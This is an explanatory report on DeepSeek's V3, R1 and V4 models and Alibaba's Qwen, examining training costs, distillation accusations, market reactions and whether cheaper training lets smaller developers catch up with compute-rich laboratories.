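# DeepSeek and cheap Chinese open-weight models as a challenge to compute concentration

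## What was released, and three views of what it means

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company that grew out of a hedge fund. It published a large language model called V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1, which works through a problem at length before answering, on 20 January 2025. Both came close to the best American models of the time on standard tests, and anyone could download them. DeepSeek put the computing cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million. Other Chinese companies have since published many downloadable models, above all the e-commerce and cloud group Alibaba with its Qwen family, and Chinese models now lead the world in downloads. Their success reopened the question of whether advanced AI must stay with the few companies that can buy the most computing power.

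### Compute, weights and concentration

Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model, mostly AI chips (GPUs) and the time they run. A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are used to predict the next token in a stretch of text. A token is a piece of text, often part of a word. During training, the model processes trillions of tokens, and a program adjusts the weights after each batch to improve the predictions. Running the finished model also takes compute. Each answer uses only a little, but the total grows with the number of users.

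Compute concentration means that a few companies and countries hold most of the world's AI compute. Bigger training runs produce better models fairly predictably, but each further improvement takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last, and training soon became too expensive for universities. The Stanford AI Index estimated that compute cost about $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares these figures with DeepSeek's. Large models are also hard to run because one copy often needs several GPUs at once. *AI* (2026), a research brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, gives this as part of the reason large corporations dominate the training of the best models.

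A company that has trained a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o or o1, keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access by the token. A company that releases an open-weight model posts the weights online, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, alter it and build on it. Open-weight models are less open than open-source ones. DeepSeek did not release its training data, as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) pointed out within weeks of the model's release. People who download the weights pay nothing for training, but they still have to pay to run the model.

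### DeepSeek V3 and R1

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Its design, a mixture of experts, divides much of the network into small sub-networks and sends each token through a few of them, so the model can store a great deal while using relatively little computation per token. DeepSeek did not invent the design, which Mercer and colleagues trace to a 2020 Google translation system. They conclude that V3's architecture, at least, was not unexpected.

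In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek reported that V3 scored 59.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 49.9% for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main general-purpose model. DeepSeek also acknowledged that V3 trailed GPT-4o on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions in English.

R1 started from V3's base model, which had only learned to predict text. DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems with checkable solutions and the training program rewards correct answers. This alone raised an experimental version's score from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American high-school mathematicians, though its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. DeepSeek then added some worked examples to the training, and the finished R1 scored 79.8%. R1 was roughly level with OpenAI's o1, the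 leading closed reasoning model, better at some things and worse at others. In DeepSeek's comparison, o1 scored 79.2% on AIME and led R1 on GPQA, 75.7% to 71.5%.

At launch, DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens for R1. OpenAI charged $15 and $60, about 27 times as much, for o1-preview, the early version of o1. A problem with 2,000 tokens of question and 10,000 tokens of reasoning and answer cost about 2 cents on R1 and 63 cents on o1-preview. GPT-4o, which did not reason at length, cost between four and five times as much as R1 per token. DeepSeek could not easily have raised its price later, because it had released R1 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. Any company with chips could offer the same model, and as Taboga notes, the cost of renting those chips limited what anyone could charge. A week after the release, shares in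 Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, fell 17%.

DeepSeek also published several much smaller models, which it made by training Qwen models and Meta's Llama models on R1's outputs, a method called distillation. Two of them beat OpenAI's o1-mini on mathematics and coding. The smaller models let people without a rack of GPUs use some of R1's ability.

### Qwen

Alibaba has published a wide range of models, more than 460 by its own count, the smallest with only about half a billion parameters. It has changed course more than once on whether to release the weights of its largest models. It kept its flagships of early 2026 closed, but on 3 August it launched Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, and promised the weights for the following week, as Zhang (2026) reported in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers*. That month it also released the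 mid-sized Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which uses 6 billion of its 125 billion parameters at a time, according to Constantin (2026) in *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B*.

Alibaba reversed its policy again with its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, which launched on 16 November and also has 2.4 trillion parameters. The company is keeping the model's weights closed, as Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max flagship AI model without open weights*, so developers can only rent it. They pay $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, which is still a quarter less than the overseas price of Qwen3.8-Max.

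Alibaba kept its best model in its own data centres but said that small and medium Qwen4 models would follow with open weights. On 4 December it published the first of these, Qwen4-35B-A3B. The model has 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active per token, and a licence that permits commercial use, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). It runs in 18 gigabytes of memory, which a good laptop has. The independent tester Artificial Analysis scored it higher than any other model below 150 billion parameters, according to *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西.

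Download counts are the usual evidence for Qwen's reach. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, counted 2,045 million downloads of Qwen models in 2026 up to mid-August. Google's models had 418 million and Meta's had 227 million, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). Hugging Face also counted 151,448 derivatives, or models that others made by modifying a Qwen model. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's finding that 180 to 210 more appeared every day.

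Alibaba claims over 3 billion downloads and over 300,000 derivatives for Qwen. The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model, by a smaller margin* presents these figures as overstated. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) instead attributes the high download figure to how Alibaba counts, since its total is cumulative and covers every platform, including its own ModelScope. No similar explanation has appeared for the derivatives figure. Qwen ranks first either way. Chinese open models overtook American ones in cumulative downloads in the summer of 2025, according to *The ATOM Report* (2026).

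Downloads are a weak measure of use, though. Hugging Face's figures miss people who use a model through a paid service, copies shared privately, and downloads from other sites. They may also count one automated system many times. More importantly, the popular Qwen models are tiny. The five most downloaded Qwen3 models of December 2025 had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and they were downloaded more than all the models that Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* tracked from OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia and three Chinese rivals combined. Two billion downloads is strong evidence that developers choose Qwen first when they want a model to adapt, but almost no evidence of how close open models are to the frontier, the most capable models publicly available.

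### The case that modest actors catch up

Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson, researchers at MIT, make the optimistic case in their working paper *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, which first appeared in 2025. Each extra dollar spent on training compute improves a model less than the last, while better chips and algorithms make every dollar go further, including a poor developer's. They argue that a company that multiplies its spending each year will at first pull away from a developer on a small fixed budget, but that the gap will later shrink because additional compute improves the leader's model less than the follower's. Users would eventually struggle to tell the two models' answers apart. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy compares this to the way personal computers and smartphones ended up nearly everywhere.

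That argument concerns people who train their own models. Published weights lower the barrier further, since a small company can start from a model that somebody else paid to train. DeepSeek describes its purpose in these terms. When it released its software for running models on large clusters in October 2026, it wrote of "more powerful intelligence at a cost everyone can afford" (quoted in Global Times, *DeepSeek announces open-sourcing inference framework DeepInfer to reduce compute costs, energy consumption*, 2026). The Chinese news report *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (观察者网, 2026) lists further reasons that DeepSeek gave in a policy document of December 2026: open weights speed up academic research, let outsiders inspect a model's behaviour, and free users from dependence on a single provider.

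A company's account of its own motives should not count for much, and its conduct is better evidence. DeepSeek has given away the weights and the tools for serving them efficiently, and the tools work on Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's.

### The case that efficiency helps the largest as well

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown made the opposing argument in a 2023 paper, more than a year before R1. Heim and Pilz summarise it in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* with an example from image recognition. Training a program to 93% accuracy on a standard set of pictures cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Many more people can therefore afford that level of accuracy, which they call the access effect. But someone with $1,000 to spend can also train a far better program than before, which they call the performance effect.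 The performance effect applies to every budget, including the largest, so by the time a small laboratory can afford to match the leader's best model, the leader has built a better one.

DeepSeek's openness arguably strengthens this argument. The company described its training methods in detail, so a rival with many times more chips can use them at a larger scale. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar argument in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He saw V3 as part of a years-long fall in costs, and expected companies to spend the savings on more capable models because greater capability is worth so much to them. He concluded that American controls on chip exports to China mattered as much as ever. Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and already favoured those controls, so the conclusion suited him, but that does not make his reasoning wrong.

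Heim and Pilz think the leaders may not stay ahead. When performance on a task has a ceiling, as in reading handwritten digits, extra capability stops being useful and others catch up. They also say that publishing a model's weights is a way for others to get past the compute barrier, and that it can't be undone. R1, for example, will remain available whatever DeepSeek decides next.

### The case that free weights leave the scarce things where they were

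Marco Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, argues that a company paying for AI wants a working service, and that the weights are only one ingredient. The service also needs software that feeds the model its instructions and handles its mistakes, connections to search engines and databases, many chips, and a supplier responsible for security and failures. Publishing the weights provides none of these. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters that ranked third in the world on one broad index. Within days Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers because it lacked the capacity to serve them.

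Revenue figures support the same view. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites Mozilla figures showing that open models account for 20% of usage and 4% of revenue. Low prices explain some of that gap, and customers benefit from paying less, so the figures are a better measure of who earns money from AI than of who benefits from it.

Taboga's usage data support his argument less well. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many different models, closed models handled about 80% of tokens in mid-2025, although they cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open ones. He attributes this to customers' loyalty to reliable, well-integrated services. By July 2026, the closed models of the four leading American laboratories handled only 23%, even though their traffic there had grown nearly fortyfold since R1's release. He notes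 that the two percentages measure slightly different things, but customers evidently do switch when the savings are large. OpenRouter also handles only a small part of the market. Its total traffic was 58 trillion tokens a week in July, while DeepSeek says that just one of its clusters now serves 155 trillion a day.

Willingness to publish weights is also scarce, and the recent evidence for this is stronger. Alibaba closed Qwen4-Max with one announcement. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek set out when it would withhold weights. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three tiers, which DeepSeek applies separately to cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek can release a model weaker than the best existing open-weight model under normal procedures. A model that matches or beats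 it needs further analysis, safety measures and approval. If a model reaches the level of the leading closed models in any of the four areas, its weights stay private unless DeepSeek can document a sufficient safety margin. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI, It's Just Making Its Smartest Future Models* (2026) adds that approval for the online service does not extend to the weights, so DeepSeek can sell access to a model without releasing its weights.

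There may be good safety reasons for all of this, but the hurdle is still highest for the models that would do most to erode the leaders' advantage. 观察者网 reports that the document had gone from DeepSeek's website by 4 December, which leaves its standing unclear and illustrates how much depends on one company. Beijing may take part of the choice away from companies. According to The Next Web, it has been weighing curbs on foreign access to China's best models.

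A similar argument applies to science. A university in a poor country can get Qwen's weights for free, but it needs chips, engineers and a way to test the results to do much with the larger models. Taboga thinks that only a small share of AI's users have all of these. The publisher has also already chosen the training data, which determines how well the model handles the students' languages.

These positions are closer in principle than they look, and much of the disagreement is about three factual questions. The first is how much DeepSeek's models cost to develop. Hundreds of organisations could afford such a model if the total were a few million dollars, but not if that sum covered only the last step of a much larger effort. The second is whether cheaper training does more for newcomers, who can suddenly afford a good model, or for leaders, who can spend the savings on a better one. The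 third is what people without large clusters, including academics and developers in poorer countries, can do with weights trained by others.

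## What DeepSeek's models cost to train

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, assuming a rent of $2 per GPU hour (one chip running for one hour). The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed for China under American export rules, with slower links between chips. Pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, took 2,664,000 GPU hours. Extending the length of text that V3 can handle took 119,000, and post-training, which taught it to follow instructions, took 5,000, for a total of 2,788,000.

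DeepSeek also reported that each trillion tokens of pre-training took 180,000 GPU hours, or 3.7 days on its cluster of 2,048 chips. At that rate, V3's 14.8 trillion tokens account for the 2,664,000 GPU hours, and the run lasted about 55 days. DeepSeek says it never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model and repeat work, which would have raised the cost.

The $2 rent is an assumption, since DeepSeek used its own cluster. Doubling it would raise the total to about $11 million, which is still low for a model of this quality. The rent matters less than how much spending the calculation leaves out.

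### Why the run needed so little compute

A common rule of thumb is that pre-training takes 6 × active parameters × tokens arithmetic operations. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For V3, 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model released five months earlier, used all of its 405 billion parameters on each of 15.6 trillion tokens, for a total of about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, about 11.5 times as many as V3.

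V3 needed fewer operations because of its mixture-of-experts design. Most of its layers contain 256 expert sub-networks, and a small router picks eight of them for each token. One further expert processes every token. If V3 had used all 671 billion parameters for every token, the same training would have taken 18 times as many operations. The design works badly when the router keeps choosing the same few experts, because the others learn little and their chips sit idle. Earlier developers penalised uneven use during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adjusted the router after every training step, making it slightly less likely to choose overloaded experts and more likely to choose underused ones.

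Experts also create a lot of traffic. DeepSeek spread them over 64 chips in eight machines, and moving data between the chips took about as long as the calculations. The research group Epoch AI estimated that one leg of this traffic could have taken more than 11 days over the slower network between machines, and its *What went into training DeepSeek R1* explains that there are several such legs. DeepSeek wrote a scheduling program, DualPipe, that keeps each chip calculating on one batch of data while another is in transit. DeepSeek also sent each token to at most four machines.

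DeepSeek saved more time by doing most of the multiplication with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. Eight bits cover only a narrow range, so one unusually large value can cause large rounding errors in the numbers around it. To limit these errors, DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scale, added up the results at higher precision and kept the most sensitive parts of the network in more exact formats. In trials on two smaller models, the method changed the training error by less than 0.25%. DeepSeek presents V3 as the first demonstration of the method on a very large model. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says that leading American laboratories had already trained this way for some time.

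Another of V3's well-known techniques mostly saves money after training. When a model generates text, it keeps data about every earlier token in memory, and long texts fill that memory quickly. V3 compresses this data, which cuts the memory needed by about 93%, according to Patel and colleagues. Pre-training does not use the stored data, so the compression did little to reduce the $5.6 million, but it helped DeepSeek charge low prices for answers.

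Training Llama took 30.8 million GPU hours, according to Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*. That is about eleven times as many as DeepSeek's model took. Dividing each model's operations by its GPU hours gives nearly the same speed for both, about 340 trillion operations per second per chip, even though DeepSeek's chips had slower links and its model's design is much harder to run efficiently. DeepSeek saved hours because its model needed fewer operations, which suggests that the techniques that reduced operations mattered most.

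These calculations also make it unlikely that DeepSeek understated the chip hours used to train V3. Epoch AI worked out that the training run used only about 23% of the chips' theoretical 8-bit speed. It found no evidence of underreporting and thought the published hours were, if anything, high for a model of this design.

### R1's $294,000

DeepSeek first published a cost for R1 in September 2025, in the supplement to its *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). Training R1-Zero, the experimental version that learned without worked examples, took 101,000 GPU hours, or about 198 hours on 512 H800s. Creating worked examples took another 5,000 GPU hours, and training R1 itself took 41,000, or about 80 hours on the same 512 chips. The total of 147,000 GPU hours comes to $294,000 at $2 per GPU hour.

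The $294,000 covers only turning V3's base model into a reasoning model. Adding the cost of training the base model brings the total to about $5.9 million. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explains this, but under a subheading that gives $300,000 as the price of the whole model. CTV News carried a Reuters report that put the $294,000 next to Sam Altman's remark that training OpenAI's foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. This compares the last stage of DeepSeek's training with all of OpenAI's.

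Outside estimates of R1's training cost were too high. Epoch AI put it at about $1 million, based partly on an assumption about how many answers the model generated at each step. Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek left the cost out of its first R1 paper because publishing it would reveal that the company used more chips than it had suggested. The figure DeepSeek later published implied only 512 chips, though that figure is the company's own.

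### What the figures leave out

DeepSeek's V3 report states that the $5.576 million figure excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data", so DeepSeek never presented it as the cost of developing the model. An ablation experiment removes one part of a design to measure how much it contributes. The figure also omits salaries and data collection. V3's post-training looks especially cheap at $10,000, partly because DeepSeek used reasoning examples from an early R1 model whose cost is not in the table. R1's figure also excludes trial runs on a 30-billion-parameter model, for which DeepSeek used older A100 chips.

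Nathan Lambert, who trains open models at the Allen Institute for AI and writes Interconnects, estimated that the pre-training experiments behind V3 used two to four times as much compute as the published total. At $2 an hour, that adds $11 million to $22 million. He based this on the usual practice of testing ideas on thousands of small models before committing to a large one. His own team had fine-tuned about 1,000 models to choose the method for one release. He estimated that a year of running DeepSeek, including its chips, electricity and 139 technical authors, cost closer to $500 million than to $5.5 million, but warned that he knew little about business costs in China.

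Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis believed that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. Most of the rest would have to be H20s, a weaker chip for the Chinese market. They estimated that the servers cost $1.6 billion and that running them cost another $944 million. They were most confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history.

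All of these numbers are uncertain. The SemiAnalysis article presents its chip count as a belief and does not explain how the firm reached it. The types of chip are also disputed. American officials told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained large volumes of H100s after the United States banned their export to China, while Nvidia said DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Lambert cites SemiAnalysis's chip count among others, so his annual estimate is not fully independent of it. High-Flyer also uses the chips for trading, and DeepSeek uses them to serve customers and develop other models, so attributing all $1.6 billion to V3 would be as misleading as ignoring it. V3's final training run used about 4% of the estimated 50,000 chips for two months.

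V3's final training runs cost about $6 million, and the compute for the whole project probably cost a few tens of millions. The organisation behind it had hardware estimated to be worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. A newcomer could avoid some of the research by following DeepSeek's published methods, but would still need its own data, trial runs and experienced engineers. In January 2025, Lambert thought it would take a few years for $5.5 million to become a realistic price for a model as good as V3.

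V3 was still cheap compared with other final runs. At the same $2 an hour, Llama's 30.8 million GPU hours would have cost about $62 million. The Stanford AI Index's figure for GPT-4, which also covers only training compute, is $79 million, or 14 times V3's. But GPT-4 was 21 months older. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls fourfold each year. On that trend, matching GPT-4 would have cost about $7 million by the time V3 appeared. They put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an American model much closer to V3 in age and ability, in the tens of millions of dollars. DeepSeek's saving over its contemporaries was therefore large, but far smaller than the gap between $5.6 million and the billions that American companies spend on AI each year.

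### Did distillation make the models cheap?

American companies say that DeepSeek also saved money by distilling their models. OpenAI and Microsoft began investigating shortly after R1's release, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters that OpenAI wrote to a committee of the US House of Representatives about the matter on 12 February 2026. OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from, and that employees had written code to collect the outputs. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters.

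Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 150,000 exchanges with its Claude models to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to another Chinese company, MiniMax. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. Others had Claude grade answers, which can supply the rewards for reinforcement learning. Anthropic says it traced the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek.

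DeepSeek had answered an earlier form of the charge when *Nature* reviewed the R1 paper. It told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, it added that V3's base model had trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but acknowledged that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told *Scientific American* that the rebuttal was as convincing as a publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not be completely sure, but he thought other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 showed that DeepSeek's method probably worked well enough without OpenAI's examples.

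The accidental copying may still have helped. Reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at finding answers it already reaches some of the time, as the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati explains in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. A base model trained on many of ChatGPT's answers might have started with an advantage. Outsiders cannot measure that advantage without DeepSeek's unpublished training data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives the company zero for disclosing how it acquires data.

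Distillation on the scale that Anthropic describes cannot explain the low cost of V3's final run. Pre-training accounted for 96% of that cost, and even at a generous 8,000 tokens each, the 150,000 exchanges would have totaled 1.2 billion tokens, less than 0.01% of V3's pre-training data. A small number of good examples can matter much more in post-training. DeepSeek used only about 800,000 in one of R1's later stages, and copying such examples is far cheaper than paying experts to write them. But this would mainly save on research and staff, which DeepSeek's figures exclude.

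Copying could also have improved the models without changing the hours of training, making them seem more impressive for their price. According to ASIS, a White House memo by Michael Kratsios similarly argues that distillation lets foreign companies release products that appear comparable on selected tests at a fraction of the cost. How much DeepSeek gained this way is unproven. Anthropic does not say which DeepSeek model used Claude's answers, when the exchanges took place or how much money they saved. OpenAI and Anthropic both compete with DeepSeek, and Anthropic uses the episode to argue for chip export controls. Their accusations are specific enough to take seriously, but they do not show that V3 or R1 would have cost much more without outputs from American models.

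### Larger models since V3

DeepSeek released V4-Pro on 24 April 2026, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, according to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The rule gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, about three times V3's total and a quarter of Llama's. If DeepSeek's chips ran as fast as they did for V3, pre-training took about 7.9 million GPU hours, or about $16 million at $2 an hour.

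That estimate leaves out V4's post-training, which was more elaborate than V3's. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, using reinforcement learning for each, and then distilled them into one.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations in pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
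| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | not in the launch announcement | unknown |

V4-Flash, the smaller model that DeepSeek released alongside V4-Pro, took about a quarter fewer operations to train than V3. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4-Flash's base model still beat the base model of V3.2, a later version of V3, on most benchmarks.

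Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, is larger still. It uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, according to the company's announcement, Kimi (2026). *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) puts its active parameters at 104 billion, so each training token took about 2.8 times as many operations as it did for V3. Moonshot says that K3's design and training methods make it about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor, K2, but the announcement doesn't include a token count or a cost. If K3 trained on as many tokens as V4-Pro, it needed about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, or roughly $33 million of compute at V3's training speed and GPU rental price.

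DeepSeek has also become less open about costs. The introduction to its V3 report includes a table of GPU hours and dollar costs, but the introduction to its V4 report gives the number of tokens without the hours or the price.

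## Does cheaper training reduce the advantage of those with the most compute?

Investors at first acted as if cheaper training did reduce that advantage. Between the market closes on 24 and 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost 17.0% of its value and the SOX index of chip companies lost 9.1%. Technology companies had planned their chip purchases on the assumption that the best models need enormous amounts of compute. If DeepSeek could train one for a few million dollars, those plans looked too large, and so did the sales expected of Nvidia.

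Shares fell again in July 2026, when Moonshot launched Kimi K3, but different companies took the worst losses. Between 15 and 17 July, Nvidia fell 4.6%, while MiniMax fell 17.1% and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), the Chinese company behind the GLM models, fell 35.1%. The S&P 500 lost 1.5% in both episodes. Taboga attributes the difference to price. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, close to what the American companies charged, and made no claim of unusually cheap training. K3 was therefore bad news mainly for other companies that sold nearly-as-good models and little else. Alibaba, which also has shops and data centres, lost only 0.7%.

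Taboga warns that these are not estimates of cause and effect. Companies were reporting earnings during both periods, and in July investors were also revaluing chip shares generally and reacting to renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. The falls are better evidence of investors' fears than of the models' effects.

### Demand for chips after R1

The fear that chip sales would fall has so far proved wrong. By Taboga's figures, Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion in the same months a year later. People also used far more of both open and closed models. Total traffic on OpenRouter grew more than a hundredfold between January 2025 and July 2026, so the leading American laboratories' closed models processed many more tokens even as their share shrank.

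Taboga sees this as a case of the Jevons paradox. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient, because people found many more uses for cheaper steam power. Likewise, if the compute needed for an AI answer falls by 90% and people ask for 20 times as many answers, total demand for compute doubles. Reasoning models and agents push demand up further because they use many more tokens on each task.

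The paradox explains how cheaper AI can benefit Nvidia, but Nvidia's revenue is poor evidence about who is ahead. The company sells to followers as well as leaders, and customers use many of its chips to run existing models instead of training new ones. Its sales could double whether the gap in capability closed or widened. Even a leader's own spending is weak evidence, since it might extend the company's lead or only maintain it.

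### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, present a simple model of how cheaper training affects the gap between developers with more and less compute. In an invented example, a university has $1 million to spend on training and a company has $1 billion. Better chips and algorithms then make every dollar go ten times as far.

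The university can now train a model that would previously have cost $10 million (the access effect), and the company can train one that would have cost $10 billion (the performance effect). The company still has 1,000 times as much to spend as the university.

The university eventually matches the company's original model. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, the rate mentioned earlier for language models, a thousandfold gain takes about five years. The company benefits from the same gains over that time, so the university stays about five years behind as long as neither budget changes and efficiency keeps improving at the same rate.

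The model assumes that everyone gets the new techniques at once and that developers can use only the AI systems they train themselves. DeepSeek made the first assumption more realistic by publishing its methods. But the second no longer holds, because DeepSeek also published its weights, and a university can download V3 even though it could never have afforded to train it.

### Do the returns to compute flatten?

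In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson expect a model five years newer to be only slightly better. If they are right, a five-year lag matters less.

Suppose, to continue the invented example, that every hundredfold increase in effective compute halves the number of avoidable errors a model makes. For every 100 avoidable errors the university's model makes, the company's makes about 35. If training both models becomes ten times more efficient, these numbers fall to 71 and 25, so the difference shrinks from 65 to 46. Two more tenfold gains shrink it to 23. The difference in errors narrows even though the company still has a thousand times as much compute.

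Gundlach and his colleagues model the error a program makes when it predicts text. They assume that the kind of text stays fixed and, more doubtfully, that small differences in error mean small differences in ability. In the example, the university's model always makes 2.8 times as many avoidable errors as the company's. That hardly matters for a single question once both models are nearly always right, but it can matter a great deal in a long task. If one mistake ruins a 500-step job, a model that errs once in 1,000 steps finishes 61% of such jobs, and a model that errs 2.8 times as often finishes 25%. Further progress would close that gap, but a similar one would appear on 5,000-step jobs. So the leader keeps a useful advantage as long as there are longer or harder jobs worth doing.

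Pilz and colleagues partly agree. They say that rapidly diminishing returns would help followers in much the same way as a performance ceiling, except in contests such as share trading and lawsuits, where a small advantage over an opponent can be worth a lot.

Both patterns appear in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for the US government. GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model when Z.ai released it in June, had caught up on problems that leading models could already solve but was far behind on those they were just learning to solve. On three sets of high-school competition mathematics, it and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use, both solved between 95% and 99.5% of the problems. On PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another programming language,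 GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%. On a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview 57%.

Some evidence suggests that extra compute improves models less than its price implies. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4, and Alibaba released a new version of Qwen3 sixteen days later. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 100 times as much compute to train as Qwen3, although it labels the Grok figure speculative. On Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Grok 4 got 147.4 and Qwen3 got 145.8, a difference well within the margin of error. xAI may have used its compute badly, and Qwen3 may have been better prepared for the benchmarks. One pair of models therefore can't settle the question, but it does show that a hundredfold advantage in compute doesn't guarantee a visible lead.

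But some new techniques may help large developers most. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson et al., 2025) separates improvements that work at any scale from those that help mainly when a developer uses a lot of compute. In its experiments with small language models, the first group combined had the same effect as up to 3.5 times as much compute. The second group made the smallest models worse and had roughly no net effect as the models grew. If much of future progress depends on scale in this way, the university in the example would not get its tenfold gain, and the ratio of effective compute would move in the company's favour. But the models tested were far smaller than any frontier model, so the benefit at large scale is an extrapolation.

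### How far behind are open-weight models?

To measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, evaluators take an open-weight model and look for the date when a closed model first did as well. Epoch AI has done this across many benchmarks and, according to its *Open-weight models*, separately for cyber tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4-Pro. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured cyber ability. The newest figure, dated 3 December, comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), who compared scores on an index from Artificial Analysis. DeepSeek gave its own estimate in the V4 technical report.

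| Source | Date in 2026 | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | April | V4-Pro | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4-Pro | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May | the best available each day since January | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months overall, 4 in cyber tasks |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months in cyber tasks |
| Epoch AI | October | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months in cyber tasks |
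| Raschka | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

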